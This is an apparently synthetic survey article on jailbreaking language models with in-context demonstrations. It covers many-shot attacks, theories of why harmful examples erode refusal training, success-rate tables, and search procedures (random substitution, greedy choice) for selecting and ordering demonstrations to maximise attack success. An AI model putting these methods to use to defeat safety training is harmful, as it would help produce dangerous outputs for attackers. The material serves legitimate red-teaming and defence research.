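# Learned selection of in-context demonstrations for jailbreak attacks on language models

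## What is a demonstration-based jailbreak, and what is there to select?

A demonstration-based jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request by first showing it examples of an assistant answering other harmful requests. The model has usually been trained to refuse such requests, but that training can fail if the prompt contains enough examples, or the right ones. An attacker may write the examples by hand, have another model write them, or take them from an existing collection, and a prompt may contain anywhere from one to several hundred. The attacker also has to choose which examples to include, and in most early work this choice was random.

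### In-context learning against refusal training

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the prompt and repeats. Large models also show in-context learning: they pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. For example, a prompt might list three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled fourth review. A capable model will usually supply the missing label, even though the prompt doesn't state the task.

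*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes such a prompt as [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new], which is k inputs with their outputs, followed by the new input. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, also called a shot, so an 8-shot prompt contains eight demonstrations. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits k. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By the spring of 2024, some models could read a million tokens or more.

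A language model first trains on internet text, which contains plenty of objectionable material that the model can reproduce. Developers therefore train it further, often on human or AI judgements of which responses are better. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this mechanism without changing the model's weights.

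Demonstrations of compliance set these two pieces of training against each other. Suppose a prompt contains harmful requests A, B and C, each followed by a helpful answer, and then request X. Refusal training favours declining X, but the pattern in the prompt favours answering it. A developer can't simply switch off the tendency to follow the pattern, because the model uses the same tendency to label film reviews.

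### From a handful of examples to hundreds

Wei and colleagues named their version the In-Context Attack. (The same paper proposes the reverse, an In-Context Defense made of example refusals.) They picked 20 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful instructions that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, compiled for testing attacks. They paired each with a harmful response and put between one and 20 of the pairs in front of the real request. To decide whether an attempt had worked they searched the response for stock refusal phrases and also ran a judge model, and a person settled the disagreements. They repeated the whole procedure three times and reported the average attack success rate, here the share of AdvBench requests that the judges counted as answered:

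| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | QWen-7B | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | no room | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | no room | no room | no room | 81% |

All four models are now old, and the columns stop where they do because the three open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens. The attack's success rate against GPT-4 barely changed with five demonstrations, then rose substantially with more. The team also tested the attack on HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' set of 510 harmful behaviours, which comes with a standard procedure and judge for scoring attacks. On HarmBench, the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 11% with no demonstrations to 65% with 20.

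There is some reason to doubt the Llama-2 column. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates consistently near zero for plain demonstrations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Wei and colleagues report 58% with ten demonstrations. The two teams used different models to write the responses in their demonstrations, which may account for some of the gap.

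Wei and colleagues also have a theory of why so few examples suffice. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one harmful and one safe, with weight λ on the harmful one. Safety training makes λ small but doesn't get it to zero. They then assume that the compliant response in any demonstration is more probable under the harmful generator than under the safe one, by a factor of at least e^Δ. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful generator by at least that factor. The model comes within ε of the harmful generator's own level of risk once

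k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

With invented values of λ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.9, so ten demonstrations are enough. If safety training made λ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seventeen demonstrations.

This theory does not distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones. It draws them all at random from one distribution of harmful requests and gives each the same guaranteed minimum Δ. It also assumes that neither generator's answers depend on the earlier conversation, which rules out any benefit from demonstrations that resemble the final request. If real demonstrations differ a lot in how strongly they shift the odds, choosing among them could greatly reduce the number of shots needed. Whether they differ that much has to be measured, because the theorem can't settle it.

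Larger context windows allowed much longer prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to 256 demonstrations, mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They had a model without harmlessness training write the question-answer pairs, then shuffled the pairs and added the real request at the end. On requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, the attack failed with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at prompt lengths of about 70,000 tokens.

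The team also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. They found that around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the unwanted behaviour. Getting a model to give the wrong yes-or-no answer is much easier than getting usable instructions out of it, so 128 shouldn't be read as a general threshold.

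The best-known result of the paper is a power law. Let n be the number of demonstrations and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, averaged over many requests. Lower values mean a more effective attack. Anil and colleagues found that this quantity follows

−E[log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra demonstrations help, and K is a floor that remains however long the prompt grows. When K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a log-log plot. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (again, invented values), one demonstration gives a value of 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. Sixteen demonstrations lower the value to 2, or about 14%, and 256 lower it to 0.5, or about 61%. An attack that looks hopeless in a short prompt can therefore work in a long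 one, and researchers can predict this from the curve well before anyone sees a successful response.

The distinction between C, the starting level, and α, the exponent, matters for judging whether a change strengthens or weakens the attack. When Anil and colleagues gave models more of the ordinary safety training, C rose and α stayed about the same, so the attack still succeeded but needed a longer prompt. Changing the format of the dialogue also changed C and barely affected α. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, meaning they learned the harmful pattern faster.

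The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia questions and logic puzzles, which is decent evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning used for harm. The curve also fits poorly with the mixture theory. If every demonstration multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, the gap to full compliance would close exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Later demonstrations seem to add less than earlier ones.

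None of these models is current, and newer ones vary widely. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, ran plain 256-shot prompts as a baseline on models from 2024 to 2026. The success rate, averaged over subsets of AdvBench and HarmBench, was 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 2.5% on each of two large open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5. It was also 0% on the much older GPT-4o, so age doesn't explain the differences.

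*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found a similar split among open models with up to 128 demonstrations. GPT-OSS-20B stayed robust throughout, while Gemma-4-31B complied more as the share of harmful demonstrations in the prompt rose. Some but not all developers appear to have largely fixed the plain attack.

### Writing, selecting and ordering

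Building such a prompt involves three tasks, which papers often conflate. Writing a demonstration means deciding which request it contains, how the response is worded, and how long it is. Selecting means choosing finished demonstrations from a pool. Ordering means deciding the sequence in which they appear.

A team that changes two of these at once can't tell which one caused the result. Zheng and colleagues, for example, alter the text of their demonstrations and search over which ones to use, so their headline success rates (above 80% on Llama-2-7B, and mostly above 95%) reflect both changes.

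Wei and colleagues focused on writing demonstrations and selected them at random. They reported the mean result of three draws. The spread across those draws would have been more useful here, since it is the simplest measure of how much the choice of demonstrations matters when everything else stays the same.

Anil and colleagues came closer to isolating selection. They kept the target requests in the "deception" category and varied where the demonstrations came from. Demonstrations from only the "discrimination" category failed, while demonstrations from every category except deception did as well as the standard attack. The pairs were written the same way in both cases, so the difference was in the composition of the set. Selecting by topic is coarser than selecting individual demonstrations, but here it changed whether the attack worked.

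Dai and Patel tested the effect of order more cleanly. They arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, all showing an assistant that complies, in five ways. On Gemma-4-31B, the rate of compliance with the final harmful request differed by 35 percentage points between putting the harmful demonstrations last and putting them first. The gap was about 19 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B. Order made little difference on GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers who study selection without controlling the order could mistake an effect of this size for an effect of which demonstrations they chose.

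### Selection as an optimisation problem

With writing out of the way, the problem has a compact form. Let D be the demonstration pool, f the target model (the model under attack) and J a judge that returns 1 if a response is harmful and answers the request, and 0 otherwise. Given a request x and a budget of n demonstrations, a selector looks for the context C that solves

maximise Pr[ J( f([C, x]), x ) = 1 ] over all C drawn from D with n demonstrations.

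The formula uses a probability because models normally pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. The formula covers only selection if C is a set, and also ordering if C is a sequence.

Many evaluations, including HarmBench, remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The target then gives one fixed response to each prompt, so the probability of compliance is either 0 or 1. This makes scoring simple, but it makes searching hard because when a selector swaps one demonstration for another and the target refuses again, the result doesn't show whether the swap helped. Most practical methods therefore optimise a proxy objective that is easier to compute and varies smoothly, such as the probability that the response opens the way a compliant one would. An attack can score well on the proxy and still produce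 little actual compliance.

The selector can also search for a single, universal context that maximises the average of J over a list of requests. This average is the attack success rate as Mazeika and colleagues define it, the sum of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of test cases. Wei and colleagues also use one set of demonstrations for every request, but they don't optimise it. Choosing a context separately for each request can give a better fit than a universal context, but it requires a new search every time.

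A trained selector has parameters fitted to feedback from earlier attempts. Its advantage is that it could propose a context for a new request immediately, because most of the searching would happen during training.

### Why nobody can try every combination

The obvious method is to test every possible context and keep the best. The published AdvBench list makes a convenient example of a pool, and Zheng and colleagues do suggest building one from it. The original paper describes 500 harmful instructions. Later updates brought the number to 520, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives the same figure for the full corpus. If each instruction has one response attached, the number of different 8-shot sets is

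520! / (8! · 512!) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷.

Testing every set of eight demonstrations for a single request would take about four million years at a thousand prompts a second. Each set also has 40,320 possible orders, so there are roughly 5 × 10²¹ distinct prompts. Four-shot prompts are more manageable, with three billion sets that would take about five weeks to test at the same speed. For 256-shot prompts, the number of sets has around 155 digits, and each prompt takes a lot of compute to process. He and Li's prompts averaged about 100,000 tokens per attack on several models.

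The pool of 520 is less varied than its size suggests. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Even if only 50 were really distinct, there would be 537 million possible 8-shot sets, and testing them all would still take about six days per request at a speed no commercial service would be likely to allow.

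Whether selection is worthwhile depends on how rare the good combinations are, which the total number of combinations doesn't show. Wei and colleagues got an 81% success rate on GPT-4 with random draws, so a perfect selector could have added at most 19 points. On a model that refuses whatever the context, a selector can add nothing. Selection has more room to help on targets where some contexts work but most don't, and the gain there depends on how well a limited search can tell them apart.

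### What the attacker can see

How well it can tell them apart depends largely on access to the target, which comes in three levels.

An attacker who has the model's weights can run it privately and compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. Zou and colleagues used gradients this way to pick individual tokens. This access is available for open models, and to the developer of a closed one.

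An attacker with access to output probabilities sends a prompt and gets back numerical scores for possible next tokens, but can't see the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues need only this access. The scores are enough to rank two contexts that both end in refusal, because one may have made compliance more likely. Not every provider offers these scores. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison because those models didn't supply the log-probabilities needed for the measurement.

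An attacker with text-only access sees only the target's response, so a query yields little more than a yes or a no from the judge. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) classes demonstration attacks as text-only because their basic form requires no further access. It lists prompt length, context window size and the model's sensitivity to extra demonstrations as the limits on their effectiveness. Selection is hardest with this kind of access. Wei and colleagues could attack GPT-4 with text alone because they weren't selecting demonstrations. A selector would need full responses for each comparison, and several per context if the target's answers vary from one try to the next.

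The interface also matters, whatever the level of access. The standard many-shot attack writes its demonstrations as fake earlier turns of a conversation. Anil and colleagues point out that this requires a programming interface, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert such turns.

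## Why would it matter which demonstrations are in the prompt?

Wei and colleagues' theory gives every demonstration the same guaranteed minimum effect, so it can't explain why an attacker would prefer one to another. Two papers from 2026 allow demonstrations to differ in their effects. One treats each demonstration as evidence about how the assistant behaves, and the other as something like a small training step. The two accounts imply different ways of choosing demonstrations, and some experiments with mixed prompts fit neither well.

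### Demonstrations as evidence

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same assumption as Wei and colleagues, that a model mixes a safe mode and a harmful mode. The paper studies models that take images as well as text, but the theory is the same for text alone.

If p is the probability of the harmful mode, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds of 0 mean that the two modes are equally likely, and log-odds of −4 mean that p is about 1.8%. The scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on it. For a prompt C, the log-odds are

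L(C) = L₀ + Σ hᵢ − Σ bⱼ − Σ rᵢₖ.

L₀ is the starting value with no demonstrations, and safety training lowers it. The term hᵢ is the evidence from harmful demonstration i. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier that demonstration is under the harmful mode than under the safe one, so a demonstration that is 2.2 times likelier contributes about 0.8. The term bⱼ is the counter-evidence from benign demonstration j. Zhang and colleagues define a benign demonstration as one whose response is likelier under the safe mode, such as a refusal. The term rᵢₖ is a penalty for overlap between harmful demonstrations i and k, which is large when both come from the same category of harm and small otherwise.

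If a model has prior log-odds of −4 for the harmful mode and each of five harmful demonstrations in the prompt adds 0.8, the total is 0 and the probability of the harmful mode is 0.5. If the demonstrations overlap and each pair's redundancy subtracts 0.1, the ten pairs lower the log-odds to −1 and the probability to about 0.27. Adding two benign demonstrations that each subtract 0.5 would lower the log-odds to −2 and the probability to about 0.12.

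Either mode can produce a harmful or a safe answer. Demonstrations change only p, the probability that the model is in the harmful mode. If the chance of a harmful answer is p_h in the harmful mode and p_s in the safe mode, the overall chance is p_s + (p_h − p_s)·p.

### How well does the two-mode model fit?

Zhang and colleagues tested the two-mode assumption on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave it various sets of demonstrations and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. After compressing these to fewer dimensions, they fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. Two clusters scored 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

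Two clusters clearly fit best, but this supports the theory less than it appears to. A model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies will probably have two kinds of hidden state, whatever mechanism determines which it does.

The team's behavioural tests are more informative. These are their success rates for text attacks, meaning the share of prohibited requests that got a prohibited response according to a GPT-5 judge:

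| Harmful demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 44% | 29% | 38% |
| 8 | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| 12 | 62% | 47% | 51% |

The team also perturbed the final request to make it more effective, so even the rates without demonstrations are not those of a plain request. They perturbed the demonstrations in the same way, and stronger perturbations raised the success rate. With eight demonstrations, the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 47% to 69% across the range they tried. This fits the idea that some demonstrations carry more evidence than others. But the stronger demonstrations were artificially altered, and some of the gain may have come from the altered request.

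They also fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their results, using the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt, the perturbation strength and the number of harm categories as inputs. The curve predicted the held-out results with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it gets the average behaviour roughly right, at least for short prompts. The test doesn't involve the hᵢ values of individual demonstrations, which a selector would need.

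The table also suggests that the first four demonstrations add more than later ones, which the simplest version of the formula doesn't capture. If the success rate is used as p, the first four demonstrations add about 1.2 to the log-odds on GPT-5.4, the next four add 0.3 and the last four add 0.5. On Qwen3-VL-8B the gains are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Equal, independent demonstrations would add the same amount each time. Overlap between demonstrations could explain the drop, but so could a one-off effect of having any demonstrations at all.

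The redundancy term can't be quite right either. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of demonstrations, so a fixed penalty per pair eventually outweighs the evidence they add. With the values from the worked example, the ninth demonstration would add nothing, the tenth would weaken the attack, and the probability of the harmful mode would never exceed about 40%. Anil and colleagues saw attacks keep improving up to 256 demonstrations, so in long prompts either the penalty per pair must shrink or the formula must stop applying.

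Newer work weakens the objection that Anil and colleagues' power law seemed to raise against all mixture theories. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from Bayes' rule and added a factor that lets each example count for more or less than one full update. They compared it with power laws and a logistic curve on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly identical (0.160 to 0.168 on a normalised scale), and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Because other curves fit equally well, they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

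Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Judging by the fitted curves, tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought it back. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, L₀ fell and the evidence in each harmful demonstration stayed about the same.

### Choosing one at a time or as a set

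Without the redundancy term, the log-odds would be a plain sum, so a selector could score each demonstration once and take those with the highest scores. For a pool of 520, it would compute 520 scores instead of searching through 10¹⁷ sets.

When demonstrations are redundant, the best individual ones may not make the best set. Suppose demonstrations A and B are worth 1.0 each but have a redundancy of 0.5, while C is worth 0.8 and overlaps with neither. A and B add 1.5, while A and C add 1.8. A selector that ranks demonstrations individually would choose A and B, the worse pair. To avoid this, it has to score whole sets, or add one demonstration at a time and rescore the remaining ones after each addition. A pool of 520 demonstrations has 134,940 pairs, which is a lot to measure but far fewer than the number of possible sets.

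How much this matters depends on the sizes of h and r. If demonstrations differ greatly in strength and overlap little, ranking them individually and taking the top ones will produce close to the best set. If they are about equally strong and overlap a lot, nearly all the gain will come from choosing a varied set. The averages that Zhang and colleagues report aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

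In Wei and colleagues' theory, the evidence that demonstrations provide doesn't depend on the final request. If so, one set of demonstrations would be best for all requests, and searching separately for each one would be a waste.

### Demonstrations as small training steps

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's hidden state at the request's last token. They plotted these states on a two-dimensional map whose axes came from harmful and harmless requests presented alone, which fall into separate regions.

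With one demonstration, the request's representation was in the harmful region. It moved steadily towards the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One interpretation is that the model stops refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing demonstrations to fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model's weights on chosen examples. The weights don't change when a model reads a prompt, but the demonstrations might shift its hidden states as if they had. The approximate shift for a request x is

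ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Loss(demonstration i),

where Z(x) is the hidden state, N is the number of demonstrations and η is the step size. Each product measures how far a training step on demonstration i would move the hidden state of this particular request.

The derivation establishes less than Chen and colleagues claim. It assumes that demonstrations act like training, because it defines the hidden state after reading them as the hidden state of a model that has taken the training step, and then simplifies the result for small steps. To support that assumption, they rely on earlier theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind these models. The division by N is also awkward, because sixteen identical demonstrations would produce the same shift as one, so η has to grow with the length of the prompt to match the drift on the map.

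Crossing the map does not guarantee compliance either. With 32 or more demonstrations, the attack succeeded on only 22% to 40% of HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A map made with harmless demonstrations would help show whether the harmful content causes the drift or any long conversation would.

In this account, however, a demonstration's effect depends on the request x, which appears in the formula. A demonstration could greatly change the model's response to one request and barely change its response to another. The selector would then need to match demonstrations to the request, and a single set used for all requests would work less well for some of them. The approximation has no redundancy term, but in real training, a near-copy of an example the model has already learned has little further effect.

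The two accounts may describe the same process. If a model's chance of refusing depends on how far its hidden state lies along some direction, moving the state a fixed distance that way is the same as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. Both accounts fit success rates that rise with the number of demonstrations, so a better test would be to measure whether the same demonstrations are strongest for every request.

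### What harmless demonstrations do

Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations in a prompt is another way to test these accounts. Dai and Patel propose three hypotheses. The model might respond to the total number of demonstrations in which the assistant complies, whether or not the requests are harmful. It might respond only to the harmful ones. Or both kinds might matter, with the harmless ones either strengthening the attack (amplification) or weakening it (dilution).

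Dai and Patel's harmful pool held 1,492 demonstrations. Their harmless demonstrations paired ordinary requests with helpful answers, unlike those Zhang and colleagues call "benign", whose responses favour the safe mode. Dai and Patel generated the answers in both pools with a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had its refusals removed, and cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, with two random draws of demonstrations for each request. Their compliance rate is the share of responses that a judge model didn't classify as refusals, so a useless answer can count as compliance. Without any demonstrations, the rate was 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, 16% for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22% for Gemma-4-31B and 34% for Llama-3.1-8B.

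The first experiment kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, at sizes from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance clearly changed with the harmful share on Llama, OLMo and Gemma at every size, so the total was not all that mattered. On GPT-OSS-20B the differences were tiny, and they were no longer statistically significant when the harmless demonstrations were rewrites of the harmful ones.

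Next they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They summarised the results with the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·ln(N_h + 1) + β₂·ln(N_b + 1),

where N_h and N_b count the harmful and harmless demonstrations. A negative β₂ means dilution. The last column is the change in the odds of compliance that the equation implies when 32 harmless demonstrations join a prompt that had none:

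| Model | β₂ | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |

OLMo behaves as the two-mode model would suggest. Either mode would answer a harmless request helpfully, so such an answer is evidence for neither. But on Gemma and Llama, harmless demonstrations act as counter-evidence. Dai and Patel suggest that these models infer a helpful and harmless persona from these demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama even complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations.

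Distance from the final request doesn't explain the dilution from harmless demonstrations, because Dai and Patel put them before the harmful ones by default, so adding more never pushed the harmful ones further from the request. Topic and style don't seem to explain the results either. The trends were the same whether the harmless demonstrations were ordinary chat requests, requests that only sound dangerous, or rewrites that kept the sentence structure of a harmful request. A selector that judges demonstrations by surface similarity could therefore choose ones that weaken the attack.

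However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless question-answer pairs worked as well as harmful ones, or better, on Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with these pairs, and even meaningless filler text worked in their place.

The main experiments of Kim and colleagues opened each prompt with a role-play instruction that already pushed the model towards compliance. When they used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. So the instruction may have led the models to comply while the long text weakened their safeguards. They also used only 50 requests. Dai and Patel's design better isolates what the demonstrations contribute, though it stops at 128 demonstrations and can't rule out a separate effect of extreme length.

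### The role of preference optimisation

Harmless demonstrations probably affect models differently because the models were trained differently. OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, which makes it possible to check this. The first version that Dai and Patel tested had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. On this version β₂ was +0.092, so 32 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of compliance with a harmful request by about 38%. The model seemed to learn from the demonstrations that it should comply with any request.

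The next version had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. β₂ dropped to −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Further reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not change β₂. Preference optimisation therefore appears to be the stage at which examples of general helpfulness stopped making OLMo more likely to answer harmful requests. This evidence comes from one model family with one training recipe, and Gemma and Llama ended up with a dilution effect that OLMo never showed.

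Experiments on toy models support this. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sequences from five sources, then trained them further to favour one source. DPO changed what the networks had learned about each source more than supervised fine-tuning did. Such a change would alter the value of individual demonstrations as well as the starting point L₀, so a selector tuned on one version of a model may need new scores after the developer retrains it.

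Dai and Patel also found that models can learn a format from demonstrations without learning to comply. They began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral label and checked whether the model copied it. Llama-3.1-8B used the label in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused. Gemma's behavior can be described with two modes, complying and refusing, where refusal overrides everything else in the prompt. But Llama seems to learn at least two things separately from the context, the answer format and whether to comply.

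When the demonstrated answers began by cheerfully agreeing to help, compliance rose by 9 to 16 percentage points on Llama and OLMo but fell by 19 to 23 on Gemma. Whether a demonstration increases or reduces compliance therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Does variety help?

If overlapping demonstrations provide the same evidence, a varied set should work better than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight harmful demonstrations drawn from one, two, four or eight categories of harm. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rates were 26%, 31%, 36% and 42%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they rose from 44% to 59%. Going from one category to eight raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 about as much as increasing the number of demonstrations from four to between eight and twelve.

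Redundancy is one explanation, but a wider set of demonstrations is also more likely to include a category close to the final request. The benefit would then come from matching, as the training-step account predicts. Anil and colleagues' results favour the redundancy explanation, since their varied prompts worked even without the target's own category.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) likewise found that drawing on several topics helped, although some topics deserved more weight than others. Their method, *PANDAS*, searches for better prompts.

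Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics over single ones. On Llama models, repeating one demonstration hundreds of times even worked better than using 512 different ones, whereas a redundancy penalty should make repetition the worst choice. The role-play instruction makes this result harder to interpret too. Kim and colleagues suggest another reason why their findings disagree with those of Anil and colleagues, which is that they took demonstrations from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Perhaps variety helps only when the content is new to the model, but nobody has tested this directly. For short prompts without an extra jailbreak instruction, the evidence that variety helps is fairly good.

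### Does order matter?

The formula for L(C) gives the same answer whatever order the demonstrations are in. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) states the assumption behind models of this type, which is that the examples are independent given the underlying concept. Their probabilities therefore multiply, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Chen and colleagues' approximation adds up training steps, and a sum doesn't depend on order either.

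That is hard to reconcile with the gaps of up to 35 percentage points that Dai and Patel found between putting the harmful demonstrations last and putting them first. Alternating and random orders did about equally well, falling between those two, while putting the harmful demonstrations in the middle worked about as poorly as putting them first. Success seems to depend on whether harmful demonstrations are close to the final request.

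The effect of order depends on how many of the demonstrations are harmful. With 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma complied 51% of the time when they came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other arrangements. It complied 22% of the time with no demonstrations, so in a bad arrangement the harmful ones could have almost no effect. With 48 harmful demonstrations, Gemma complied slightly more often when they alternated with the others (72.5%) than when they came last (68.3%).

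Refusals show a similar pattern. While working on a defence, Chen and colleagues added one example of a refused request to a 32-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack's success rate on HarmBench was 63.5% without the example, 58% with it at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle. Placing it after the final request cut the rate to 4.2%, but that changes more than the position, because the refusal then follows the request the model is supposed to answer.

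An appendix to the PANDAS paper seems to contradict this. The researchers shuffled the demonstrations in 30 successful many-shot prompts and retested the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Most still worked, and prompts that had failed before shuffling still failed. Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give no exact rates. Some of the successful prompts may also have been strong enough that shuffling could weaken them without making them fail.

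The results are compatible if later demonstrations carry more weight. In a hypothetical prompt with four positions weighted 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, two harmful demonstrations worth 1 each and two harmless ones worth −0.5 each add 1.3 to the log-odds when the harmful ones come last, but only 0.1 when they come first. If all four demonstrations are harmful and worth 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the best order adds 2.86 and the worst adds 2.74. Order hardly matters in the second prompt because a strong harmful demonstration is always next to the request.

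Ma and colleagues shuffled prompts of the second kind and used the result to justify searching over topics but not order. This is reasonable when the demonstrations are about equally strong. Larger differences in strength within a pool make selection more useful, but they also make it riskier to ignore order.

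## How are demonstrations selected by search, and how much does it help?

If demonstrations differ in strength, a search that compares contexts should find a better context than a random draw. Three published methods search in different ways. Zheng and colleagues start with a random context and swap demonstrations in and out. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (Hua and Wei, 2025) builds the context one demonstration at a time. Ma and colleagues search for the best mix of topics and choose the individual demonstrations at random.

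These papers also describe formatting devices and ways around filters, which change the text of a prompt rather than the choice of demonstrations. Only the ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and keep the rest, show how much selection contributes.

### Random substitution

Zheng and colleagues' method, demo-level random search, works on one harmful request at a time. It draws n demonstrations at random from a pool of 512 and places them before the request. The search tries to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model's answer will begin with the word that opens the compliant answers in the pool.

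Each step of the search makes eight copies of the current context and, in each copy, replaces the demonstration at a random position with a random one from the pool. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new context unless its loss is higher than the lowest so far. For example, suppose the context is A, B, C, D and the opening word has a probability of 2%. If replacing C with F raises this to 5% and no other copy does better, the next step starts from A, B, F, D.

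The search stops after 128 steps and 1,024 scored contexts, a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁷ possible 8-shot sets. The attacker only needs a set that works, even if it is far from the best one. Scoring each context takes little compute because the model computes the probability of a single word and doesn't write an answer. The attacker needs access to output probabilities but not gradients.

### Greedy choice

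Hua and Wei object that a random starting context may contain demonstrations that weaken the attack, and the search must then use steps to remove them. A good demonstration may also end up in a poor position. Their demo-level greedy search therefore starts with no demonstrations.

At each step, the search draws 64 candidates from the pool and discards any whose request is too similar to the target request. It tries each remaining candidate in front of the demonstrations already in the context and keeps the one that most reduces the perplexity of a compliant opening, repeating this until there are n demonstrations. The first demonstration chosen therefore ends up right next to the final request, where Dai and Patel's results suggest that demonstrations have the most influence.

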